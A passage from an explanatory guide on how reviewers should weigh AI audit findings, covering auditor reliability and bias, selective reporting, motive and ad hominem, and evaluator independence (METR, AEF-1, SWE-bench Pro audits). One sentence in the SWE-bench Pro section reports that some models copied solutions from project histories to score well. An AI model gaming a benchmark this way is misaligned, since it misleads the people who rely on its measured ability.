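In the main example, the committee's belief differed by almost ten points depending on whether the auditor was neutral or hostile. The pharmacist's check removes most of that difference, leaving a gap of three points if the pharmacist finds the fault and about two if not. Judging by the table, the committee should spend more time assessing the auditor's competence than its hostility. Before any check, moving *r* from 80% to 20% lowers belief in an accusation by more than 30 points, while moving *a* from 50% to 100% never lowers it by more than 14.

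The gap closes only because the check is strong enough to push both probabilities close to 0% or both close to 100%. Any check multiplies both sets of odds by the same number, so the hostile auditor's odds remain two thirds of the neutral one's. After a positive result from a weak check, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probabilities would be 69% and 60%, nearly as far apart as before. A committee can therefore stop arguing about the auditor's grudge only if its check is strong.

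Once the pharmacist has tested for the fault, the auditor's report has only a modest effect on belief. Without the report, a positive check would still have raised the committee's belief that the fault existed from 20% to 82%, and a negative one would have lowered it to less than 3%. The report was useful mainly for identifying which fault to test for.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

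- The committee can put numbers on *r* and *a*. In practice it will be guessing, and should try several values, as the table does.
- A reliable auditor makes no mistakes, and an unreliable auditor's report has no connection with the facts. Real auditors are usually somewhere in between.
- The auditor's reliability doesn't depend on whether this particular chatbot has the fault.
- The pharmacist tests the same claim as the auditor, on the same version of the system.
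- The check's errors are independent of the auditor's.

The last assumption is the easiest to break without noticing. If the pharmacist uses the auditor's scoring rule, and that rule wrongly counts some safe doses as dangerous, the pharmacist will often repeat the auditor's false accusations. If the pharmacist repeats 30% of them instead of 5%, the ratio for a positive check drops from 18 to 3, and the committee's probability should be 69% or 60%, not the 93% or 90% it calculated.

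Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested whether people allow for such links. They asked 100 participants how likely a UK stock market crash was within six months, and the average answer was 29%. It rose to 65% after three economists had each predicted a crash. When participants then supposed that all three had studied at the same school and used the same models, the average fell to 32% if the school was bad and to 55% if it was excellent. So people do discount agreement between sources when told that the sources share a background, which means the hospital committee has to ask whether they do.

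### When a hostile auditor reports no fault

An auditor's bias towards accusing makes its accusations weaker evidence of a fault, but its acquittals stronger evidence that the system is sound. If the neutral auditor says the chatbot is sound, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, and belief in the fault falls from 20% to about 8%. A hostile auditor that accuses 90% of the time when unreliable would call a faulty chatbot sound only 5% of the time and a sound one 55% of the time. The ratio is then one eleventh, and belief falls to about 2%. If the auditor always accuses when unreliable (*a* = 1), belief falls to zero, because it clears a system only when it is reliable and the system is sound.

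The figure of zero is unrealistic because it assumes that reliable auditors miss nothing. If a reliable auditor overlooks one fault in five, belief in a fault after a clean statement is about 10% for the neutral auditor and 5% for the one that always accuses when unreliable, so a clean statement from the hostile auditor is still stronger evidence.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to an auditor that leans towards the developer. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 11 and raises the committee's belief from 20% to 73%.

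The reasoning so far applies to an auditor that explicitly says it tested for the dosing fault and did not find it. A hostile auditor that finds nothing may publish nothing, or write about something else. The committee can therefore learn a good deal by going through the auditor's complaints and asking it directly about the faults it did not mention.

### Tests that the auditor did not publish

Selective reporting means publishing the tests that showed a fault and omitting those that did not. It can mislead readers even when every published transcript is genuine.

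Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor that makes 2,000 attempts has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. Publishing that one transcript proves that the chatbot can give a dangerous dose, but not how often it does, because the transcript would look the same if the chatbot had failed on the first attempt. If the committee learns that there was one failure in 2,000 attempts, it can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of roughly one in 80,000 to one in 360. One failure in a single attempt would give an interval of 2.5% to 100%.

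Here the fault is real and only its frequency is in doubt. When tests can give false alarms, selection can also make a sound chatbot look faulty. Suppose an auditor runs 20 independent tests for the dosing fault, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. On a sound chatbot, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the auditor publishes one alarm and leaves out the other tests, a reader will take it for the result of a single test. With the pharmacist's error rates, a single positive test would have a ratio of 18 and would raise belief from 20% to 82%. But this auditor would almost certainly get an alarm from a faulty chatbot, and would get one from a sound chatbot 64% of the time. The true ratio is about 1.6, so belief should rise only to 28%.

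In the Bovens and Hartmann model, an auditor can acquire a high *a* by running many tests and publishing the worst result, without being dishonest about any individual test. The auditor may even have come to believe, after seeing the results, that the other 19 tests were badly designed.

The committee can ask for all 20 results. A sound chatbot would produce one alarm on average, and five or more only about once in 400 times, while a faulty one would produce about 18. Alternatively, the committee can have someone repeat the test that gave the alarm, with fresh attempts. If the second result is also positive, belief that the chatbot is faulty rises from 28% to about 88%, since nobody selected the second test for its result. Repeating the test helps only with alarms that arise by chance, because a test with a built-in flaw will give the same false alarm again.

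Developers can also choose which results to publish. If each test misses a real fault 10% of the time, a developer that runs 20 tests on a faulty chatbot has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. A committee that asks the auditor for its unpublished runs should also ask the developer for theirs.

### Whether an accusation can count in the developer's favour

In the Bovens and Hartmann model, a source is either reliable or unreliable, and the worst possible auditor is uninformative. The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere instead allow a range of reliabilities, from a source that is always right to one that is always wrong. Their model draws on research into how knowledge spreads among people who talk to each other, including Angere's *Knowledge in a Social Network* (2010). The reader assigns probabilities across the range and revises them as reports come in.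 If the reader thinks the source is wrong more often than right, its report becomes evidence for the opposite.

Suppose the committee believes an auditor is right only 30% of the time, whether the system is faulty or sound. An accusation from it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, which lowers the committee's belief in the fault from 20% to about 10%.

The committee starts out 80% confident that the chatbot is sound. If the auditor is again a symmetrical source, an accusation should make the committee think a fault more likely than not only if the auditor is right more than 80% of the time. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) used this rule to train and test language models. A source contradicted the model's answer and gave its own probability of being right, and the model was supposed to switch only if that probability exceeded the model's confidence in its first answer.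 After training, the models needed a higher stated reliability to switch when they had been more confident, and they followed the stated figure over the source's prestige. Unlike these models, the committee isn't told how reliable its source is.

Few auditors' accusations should count in the developer's favour. For that to happen, the auditor must accuse sound systems more often than faulty ones, which gives a ratio below 1. An auditor that accuses every system has a ratio of exactly 1. A rival might have a ratio below 1 if it attacked only its strongest competitors and those also had the safest products. The committee would need a record of such accusations and how they turned out before assuming this.

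People can find a claim less convincing after learning that it came from an unreliable speaker. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people, recruited largely through Lund University in Sweden, to rate how convincing various claims were on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants then learned who was making each claim and rated it again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On average, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.8 points and unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.7. In a repeat of the experiment with 79 people from the online job site Mechanical Turk, the changes were +2.2 and −1.7.

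The Olsson and Angere model describes the participants better than the Bovens and Hartmann model, under which the unreliable speakers would have left the ratings unchanged. But the participants' reaction may not have been justified, because they had only a one-line description of each speaker and no evidence that the speaker was wrong more often than right. A committee that hears only that an auditor is "a known enemy of the company" is in a similar position, and may feel safer about the chatbot because of who attacked it.

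### Distrusting an auditor because the finding is unwelcome

So far the committee's trust in the auditor has affected its view of the finding. The influence also runs the other way. When someone makes an improbable claim, the claim is some evidence that the speaker is unreliable. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, if *h* is the prior probability of the fault, the chance that the auditor is reliable changes after an accusation from *r* to

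*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

This is lower than *r* whenever *h* is lower than *a*. In the running example, the neutral auditor's accusation cuts the committee's trust from 50% to 29%, and the hostile auditor's cuts it to 17%. The same accusations raise the committee's belief in the fault, to 43% and 33% respectively. A single report can therefore make a reviewer more convinced of a claim and less trusting of the person making it. Participants in the stock market experiment reacted this way. After the first economist predicted a crash, they thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable, and their trust recovered as the other economists agreed.

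Collins and colleagues tested this direction separately. In one experiment, 131 people rated a speaker's reliability before and after hearing a claim. Expected claims raised the rating by about 0.5 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.1. In a second version with 79 people from Mechanical Turk, expected claims again raised the rating by 0.5 points, but unexpected ones lowered it by only 0.2 (95% interval −0.64 to +0.22), so they may have had no effect. The unexpected claims may have been less surprising to this group. A similar group from Mechanical Turk rated them 4.3 out of 10 on average for convincingness before hearing who made them, compared with 3.0 in the Lund sample.

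A third experiment, with 416 people, included no mention of reliability. Participants read one claim by a speaker, then rated a second, neutral claim by the same speaker. Those who had first read an expected claim rated the second one 0.64 points higher than those who had first read an unexpected one. Comparisons with a control group, which saw only the second claim, were inconclusive. But the difference between the two main groups suggests that people carry an impression of a speaker from one claim to the next without prompting.

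The claims surprised the participants, but nobody had shown them that the claims were false. Collins and colleagues point out that surprising claims give people far more occasions to lose trust in a source than proven errors do, and warn that this could drive groups apart, as each side comes to distrust whoever disagrees with it.

One danger for a reviewer is counting the same surprise twice. The committee's 43% already allows for the chance that the neutral auditor is unreliable. If the committee lowers its trust in that auditor to 29% because of the accusation, then uses the 29% to judge the same accusation again, it gets 31% instead of 43%. The same mistake with the hostile auditor gives 23% instead of 33%.

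Lost trust also accumulates. Suppose the neutral auditor reports two more faults, each with a prior of 20%, and nobody checks any of the three. The committee's trust in the auditor drops from 50% to 29% after the first report and to 14% after the second. The first report raised the committee's belief in the reported fault from 20% to 43%, but the third raises it only from 20% to 25%. This is reasonable if 20% was a fair prior each time. But if the committee was complacent and should have started at 60%, the first report should have raised its trust in the auditor to 55%. In that case the loss of trust comes entirely from the committee's mistaken prior, and each further warning makes that mistake harder to correct.

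The worst form of this error is to treat a finding as improbable because it is unwelcome. The formula includes only the probability of the fault. If the committee has announced the purchase, or its chair has championed the chatbot, a fault would be embarrassing but no less likely. Someone who dislikes a conclusion can easily give it a low prior, and the formula will then make the auditor look unreliable. That person can mistake this for careful reasoning about sources.

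The committee need not try to ignore who the auditor is, and it probably couldn't. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, found that people are very sensitive to whether an attack on a speaker's character is relevant to the claim, and thought it highly unlikely that jurors could switch this off when a judge told them to. People can also use such information quite well. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, studied the argument that something must be bad because Hitler did it. They calculated how convincing the argument should be, using each participant's own stated probabilities in two experiments and frequencies they had given the participants in a third. The participants' ratings matched the calculated values well.

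The match between Bayes' rule and the ratings in the first two experiments is an encouraging sign that the arithmetic was sound. But the ratings could match perfectly even if the stated probabilities were badly wrong, for example because they reflected prejudice.

Letting trust depend on results rather than on surprise helps. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, use simulations to compare these two strategies, which they call outcome-based and expectation-based updating. Under outcome-based updating, the committee revises its trust in the auditor when the pharmacist's results come in. If the check confirms the fault, trust in the neutral auditor rises from 29% to 62%. If it doesn't, trust falls to 5%. Confirmation raises trust in the hostile auditor less, from 17% to 45%, which is still below the original 50%, because an auditor that accuses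 whenever it is unreliable will sometimes be right by accident. Trust in the hostile auditor can rise above 50% only if it clears a system that turns out to be sound.

The committee can also write down its prior and its estimates of *r* and *a* before it opens the report. If it later wants to lower *r*, it should be able to give a reason other than the report's conclusion, such as a missing log or a transcript that isn't on the developer's server. Evidence about the auditor's real motives can justify changing *a*, as long as the committee would have given that evidence the same weight if the auditor had found nothing wrong.

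## Allowing for the auditor's motives

The hospital committee now learns that the auditor who reported the dosing fault works for a company with a competing chatbot. The developer says the committee should therefore dismiss the finding. The auditor answers that the dose is dangerous no matter who reports it. An auditor's motive is whatever the auditor stands to gain or lose from a finding. This can be money, a rival's embarrassment, support for a political cause, or access to the developer's next model.

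### The ad hominem argument and Walton's reply

Attacking a claim by attacking the person who makes it is called arguing ad hominem, and logic textbooks have usually treated it as a fallacy. Whether the chatbot gives a dangerous dose depends on the chatbot, so the auditor's salary cannot prove anything about the dose. The developer has an interest too, so if having an interest were enough to refute a claim, the auditor's accusation and the developer's denial would both be false, which is impossible.

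The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) and other books that ad hominem arguments are often reasonable. Someone with a stake in a conclusion is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides, so it is fair to give their word less credit. But better evidence can override this reason for doubt, and treating it as a refutation is a fallacy because the claim may still be true.

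Walton also thought that taking sides is often harmless, as when a lawyer argues for a client. It becomes a problem when someone argues for one side while claiming to conduct a neutral inquiry. By that standard, the committee has less reason to complain about an auditor that openly works for a rival than about one that calls itself independent and doesn't disclose who employs it.

An auditor's motives matter for some parts of its report and not for others. In James Boswell's *Life of Johnson*, Samuel Johnson compares testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the strength of the archer, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard when a child shoots it. If the auditor writes that it made 500 attempts and left none out, the committee has only its word, so the auditor's motives are relevant. If it writes that a dose is above the legal maximum, the committee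 can look up the maximum without relying on the auditor.

The auditor's motive therefore matters mainly for claims the committee must take on trust. It still matters a little for claims the committee has checked, because it may have determined which facts the auditor looked for. For example, a rival that tests only doses will never report that the chatbot is unusually good at spotting dangerous drug combinations.

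### What readers do when they know who paid

Medical researchers have tested how readers respond to a source's interests. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American internists short abstracts of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour, through features such as blinding, sample size and dropout rate (*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, NEJM, 2012). They also varied whether its funding came from industry, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no external source.

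The table gives the main results as odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means a less favourable rating. The last column shows what a 50% chance of a favourable rating would become under each ratio.

| Comparison | What the physicians rated | Odds ratio (95% interval) | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rigour against medium | Willingness to prescribe | 3.07 (2.18–4.32) | 75% |
| Low rigour against medium | Willingness to prescribe | 0.64 (0.46–0.89) | 39% |
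| Industry funding against none listed | Willingness to prescribe | 0.68 (0.49–0.94) | 40% |
| Industry funding against none listed | Confidence in the results | 0.71 (0.51–0.98) | 42% |
| Industry funding against none listed | Rigour of the trial | 0.63 (0.46–0.87) | 39% |
| Industry funding against NIH funding | Willingness to prescribe | 0.52 (0.37–0.71) | 34% |

The physicians marked down industry-funded trials at every level of rigour. The step from medium to high rigour had by far the largest effect, but labelling a trial as industry-funded hurt it about as much as lowering its rigour from medium to low. BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reports that physicians were half as willing to prescribe after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. The "half" refers to odds, so the fall in probability is smaller, as the last row shows. The physicians knew that the trials were fictional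 and that the study was about funding, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

Jeffrey Drazen, then the journal's editor-in-chief, objected in an editorial that the quality of the full study report should determine how a trial influences practice. He added that NIH-funded investigators have incentives too, such as promotion and recognition. The post on the journal's blog sides with the physicians, on the grounds that an abstract, or even an eight-page article, cannot show every decision behind a trial. A company may run a large, randomised, blinded trial and still never publish its negative studies, compare its drug with a weak alternative, or swap the planned outcome for one that looks better.

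Later evidence gives this defence some support. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies. The industry studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding, so what those checks measure mostly doesn't explain the difference. Bias is one explanation, though companies may also choose more promising drugs to test. The weakest part of the physicians' response is that they rated the described methods themselves as less rigorous. They could have kept their rating of the methods unchanged and instead doubted what the abstract omitted.

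One reader replied to Drazen in the comments that his journal takes industry money and profits from selling reprints. This ad hominem argument fails because Drazen had published his reasoning, and the journal's income makes that reasoning no better or worse. The income would have been relevant if he had asked readers to take his word that the industry trials he had seen were sound.

By contrast, reviewers in a trial with real papers did not noticeably mark papers down when they were told of the authors' conflicts of interest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, which covered 1,480 manuscripts submitted to the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and 838 peer reviewers. Reviewers randomly chosen to see the authors' conflict-of-interest statements gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5,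 and the others gave 2.70. Where the authors had conflicts to disclose, the scores were 2.96 and 2.85, a difference of 0.11 with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.26.

Kesselheim's physicians had an abstract and John's reviewers had a full manuscript, so readers may rely less on motive when they have more to examine. That would be sensible, but the two trials also differed in many other ways, and the reviewers may have ignored the disclosure statements or not known what to do with them. Some adjustment might have been justified, because even a full manuscript doesn't reveal unpublished analyses. The hospital committee can't tell from a disclosure alone how much to adjust or which claims to adjust.

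### How the side that hires an expert affects the result

Readers' reactions don't show whether interests change findings. The best evidence on that comes from courts, where each side hires its own experts. Opposing experts often disagree, but this could be because lawyers pick experts who already agree with them.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out that explanation. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same case files, and randomly led them to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap that large means a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a defence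 expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

The experts used two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised requires the assessor to judge traits such as glibness and lack of remorse, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. The shift was larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which leaves more to judgement. This suggests that allegiance affects scores through the assessor's judgement, though the comparison involves only two instruments, which also differ in other ways.

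The same thing could happen to the claim that the chatbot gives dangerous doses in 40% of attempts. Suppose that in 100 transcripts, 10 doses are plainly dangerous, 60 are plainly safe and 30 are borderline, perhaps slightly above the recommended maximum. A scorer from the rival company could count every borderline dose as dangerous and report 40%, while a scorer from the developer could count none and report 10%. Neither would have to invent anything, and each could sincerely defend their rule. The committee can settle a scoring rule in advance and give the pharmacist transcripts from both companies' chatbots with the names removed, so that the pharmacist has no way to favour either company.

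### Why whistleblower law sets motive aside

A finding may also come from one of the developer's employees, who may be angry about a lost promotion. European whistleblower law treats whether such a person deserves protection and whether the report is accurate as separate questions.

Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it and used one of the directive's reporting routes. Their motives are irrelevant to protection, according to Recital 32, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Under the same recital, people who report false information by honest mistake are still protected, but people who do so knowingly are not.

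A protected report can still be wrong. The recipient has to check it, because Article 5 defines "follow-up" as action to assess the accuracy of the allegations and, where relevant, to address the breach. A vengeful employee gets the same protection as a public-spirited one with the same grounds for belief, and what happens to the accused organisation depends on whether the allegations are true.

Britain made a similar change in 2013. Until then, whistleblowers were protected only if they reported in good faith, so employers could shift the focus of a hearing from the breach to the employee's character. Protection no longer requires good faith, but a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25% if it was lacking.

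The directive covers information people acquire through their work, including work for contractors and suppliers. It could therefore cover evaluators inside an AI company in the EU if the breach concerns a listed subject, such as product safety or public health. It probably would not cover a rival's researcher who tests the chatbot from outside. But the committee can still apply the same principle by deciding whether a finding deserves investigation before it considers why the auditor made it.

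### Why AI evaluators may be too lenient

The rival in the hospital example gains if the chatbot fails. Many of the organisations that evaluate the most advanced AI models have the opposite incentive, because a damaging finding could lose them the developer's goodwill. NPR quotes a METR disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some laboratory staff, and that some people working on the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR is funded by donations, so it depends on the companies mainly for access and computing rather than money.

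Accenture has a commercial interest as well. Its staff at Faculty evaluate Anthropic's models while another part of the consultancy helps Anthropic promote its tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention the potential conflict, according to NPR. A well-known precedent in accounting is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning more from it for consulting than for the audit.

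Developers also have some control over what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators as recently as 5 October. Anthropic's chief executive had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in talks with some evaluators.

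Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. All of this is consistent with the promises if "confidential" has a narrow meaning, but another source told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as a trade secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk.

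The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in offers more direct evidence that dependence affects reports. METR and Redwood Research said they had changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This concern was about access for the whole field, so even an evaluator with no wish to work for OpenAI again could have shared it.

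In the source model, a lenient evaluator has a low *a*, so its accusations deserve more weight and its reassurances less. Similarly, US courts can admit a second-hand statement by an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

Some pressures on these evaluators favour alarming findings over lenient ones. Alarming results may help a nonprofit raise money if its donors fear an AI catastrophe. The same evaluator can be under pressure to be polite to a company and to be alarming about the technology, and these pressures need not cancel out. A reviewer has to work out which applies to the particular finding.

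METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026 shows how hard it can be to allow for an auditor's motives. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

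Readers have to take so much on trust that motive ought to matter a good deal, but it is unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high figure would advertise its progress before its planned stock market listing and support its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. A low one would make its work look less dangerous. Readers who can't tell which way an interest would bias an estimate have no reason to move it up or down, but they should be less certain of it.

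### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

Evaluators have tried to deal with these conflicts themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote a voluntary standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped to write it, has described how it applies the main terms:

- It discloses its funding, or the absence of any, and never accepts money that depends on the results.
- No AI developer may have organisational or financial control over its work.
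- It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports.
- Developers see reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.
- It states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further, calling for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies. Accenture would be unsuitable unless its other work with Anthropic is insignificant. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. These measures would directly address the pressure towards leniency, which disclosing a dependence does not reduce.

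Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two long criticisms of the forum, doubts that its members are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had similar links to the organisations that assessed them. He also quotes a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

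Bak-Coleman gives sources for the individual links, so they are easy to check, but their implications are less certain. He expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that his point is about the structure and how it looks to the public. That is a fair argument about whether the public will accept these evaluators, but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular finding is accurate, because nobody has yet tested AI evaluators for bias as Murrie and colleagues tested forensic experts. Complete separation from the industry would also be difficult because, as evaluators themselves point out, too few people have the right expertise and no ties to it.

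After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the forum referred him to AEF-1. He responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) by going through the standard's 19 pages. His most convincing objection is that the AEF-1 checklist covers evaluation staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not those who have just left the developer, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

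In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was literally correct. His link for the job talks leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed the conflict even though no specific question called for it. AEF-1 does have a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, so the gap is in the checklist. It would help a careless or evasive evaluator more than a candid one.

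Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. If the stake did influence Goodfire, Goodfire's reports on OpenAI would presumably be harsher. On panels that write American heart-disease guidelines, a member with ties to a competitor can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, an evaluation team could let someone with such ties run tests but not score them.

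Even full disclosure of an auditor's incentives may not be enough for readers to correct for them. In a study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who were paid more when the estimates were too high inflated their advice more if they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The study was a laboratory game with no professional reputations at stake, but it is a reason to prefer rules that change an evaluator's incentives over rules that only reveal them.

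Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. An evaluator's next payment would depend less on the company it had just criticised, although each company could still refuse access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power requires laws that make outside evaluations compulsory and specify how extensive they should be.

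### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI, a large AI developer, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. SWE-bench Pro is Scale AI's test of AI coding ability. A system has to fix a bug or add a feature in real software, and automated tests decide whether it has succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI had a stake in the result, so a reader has the same problem as the hospital committee, even though OpenAI was criticising a benchmark rather than an AI system.

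OpenAI has a stake in the audit's findings. Developers compete for position on such tests, and in 2025 Meta, one of OpenAI's competitors, bought 49% of Scale AI, which developed SWE-bench Pro. But the audit also embarrassed OpenAI. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for the older test, and the company now had to withdraw that advice. Arguing further about motive would not establish whether the tasks work.

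Other people's checks are more useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable because they were ambiguous or because the tests were too narrow, sometimes requiring the exact names the original programmers had used. The ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. That is a different fault, so it supports the claim that scores are unreliable but not the 30% figure.

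Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three stages of human checking, including verification of the tests. This is a reason to expect fewer broken tasks, but it is not a measured error rate. A reader can be confident that a substantial share of the tasks are faulty, though the exact share is uncertain. The difference between 30% and 15–24% may come from different definitions of a bad task. Deciding what counts as a bad task is the kind of borderline judgement on which Murrie's experts tended to favour whoever had hired them, so OpenAI's interest still matters when judging the exact percentage.

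OpenAI's interest may also have affected which benchmark it examined. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that the February audit of the older test, SWE-bench Verified, may have been partly strategic, because models can do well on a compromised benchmark by remembering the answers, which may inflate the scores of OpenAI's rivals. A developer that audits only the tests it dislikes can report every fault accurately and still lead readers to think those tests are worse than the rest. Readers would need to see the same audit applied to other benchmarks before concluding that.

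Misreporting can exaggerate a finding even when nobody has a motive to exaggerate it. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI had examined only 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and 59.4% was the share of those 138. It found flaws in 82 tasks, about 16% of the whole set, and did not examine the other 362.

### Adjusting a finding's weight for motive

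The committee can deal with the rival's report in the following order.

1. Decide whether to investigate before discussing motive, going by the possible harm and the cost of a test.
2. Write down what the auditor gains or loses from each possible result, including future jobs and access. Do the same for the developer. If the direction of an interest is unclear, widen the range of uncertainty and leave the estimate where it is.
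3. Remove the claims that someone else has checked, such as a dangerous dose that the pharmacist has seen.
4. For each remaining claim, ask how the interest could have changed it. The 40% figure could be too high because of the prompts, the scoring or omitted runs, and the committee can ask for the material to check each of these.
5. Discount only what is still on trust. In the source model, that means raising *a* for an auditor that gains from accusing and lowering it for one that loses, while leaving *r*, the committee's trust in the auditor's work, as it was.
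6. See whether the adjustment would change the decision. If the committee would delay the purchase at a 33% chance of a fault as well as at 43%, it can stop arguing about the rival and spend the time on another test.

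## Allowing for a hostile or overconfident manner

The rival's report on the hospital's chatbot also has a furious tone. It calls the developer reckless, says the fault is beyond doubt and argues its case very well. Some committee members find this convincing, while others want to throw the report away. Both groups are reacting to its manner, meaning its tone, confidence and rhetoric. Several experiments show how readers react to manner, but there is much less evidence on whether an angry or very confident auditor is more likely to be wrong, which is what the committee needs to know.

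### Hostility

In *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019) had people watch a scientific debate online. They introduced one speaker as either a scientist or a lobbyist and had him use either neutral or aggressive language. Viewers trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist, but his affiliation didn't affect how credible they found his information. Aggressive language lowered both their trust in him and the credibility of his information. Readers may therefore discount a rude auditor's findings more than those of a polite auditor with an obvious interest.

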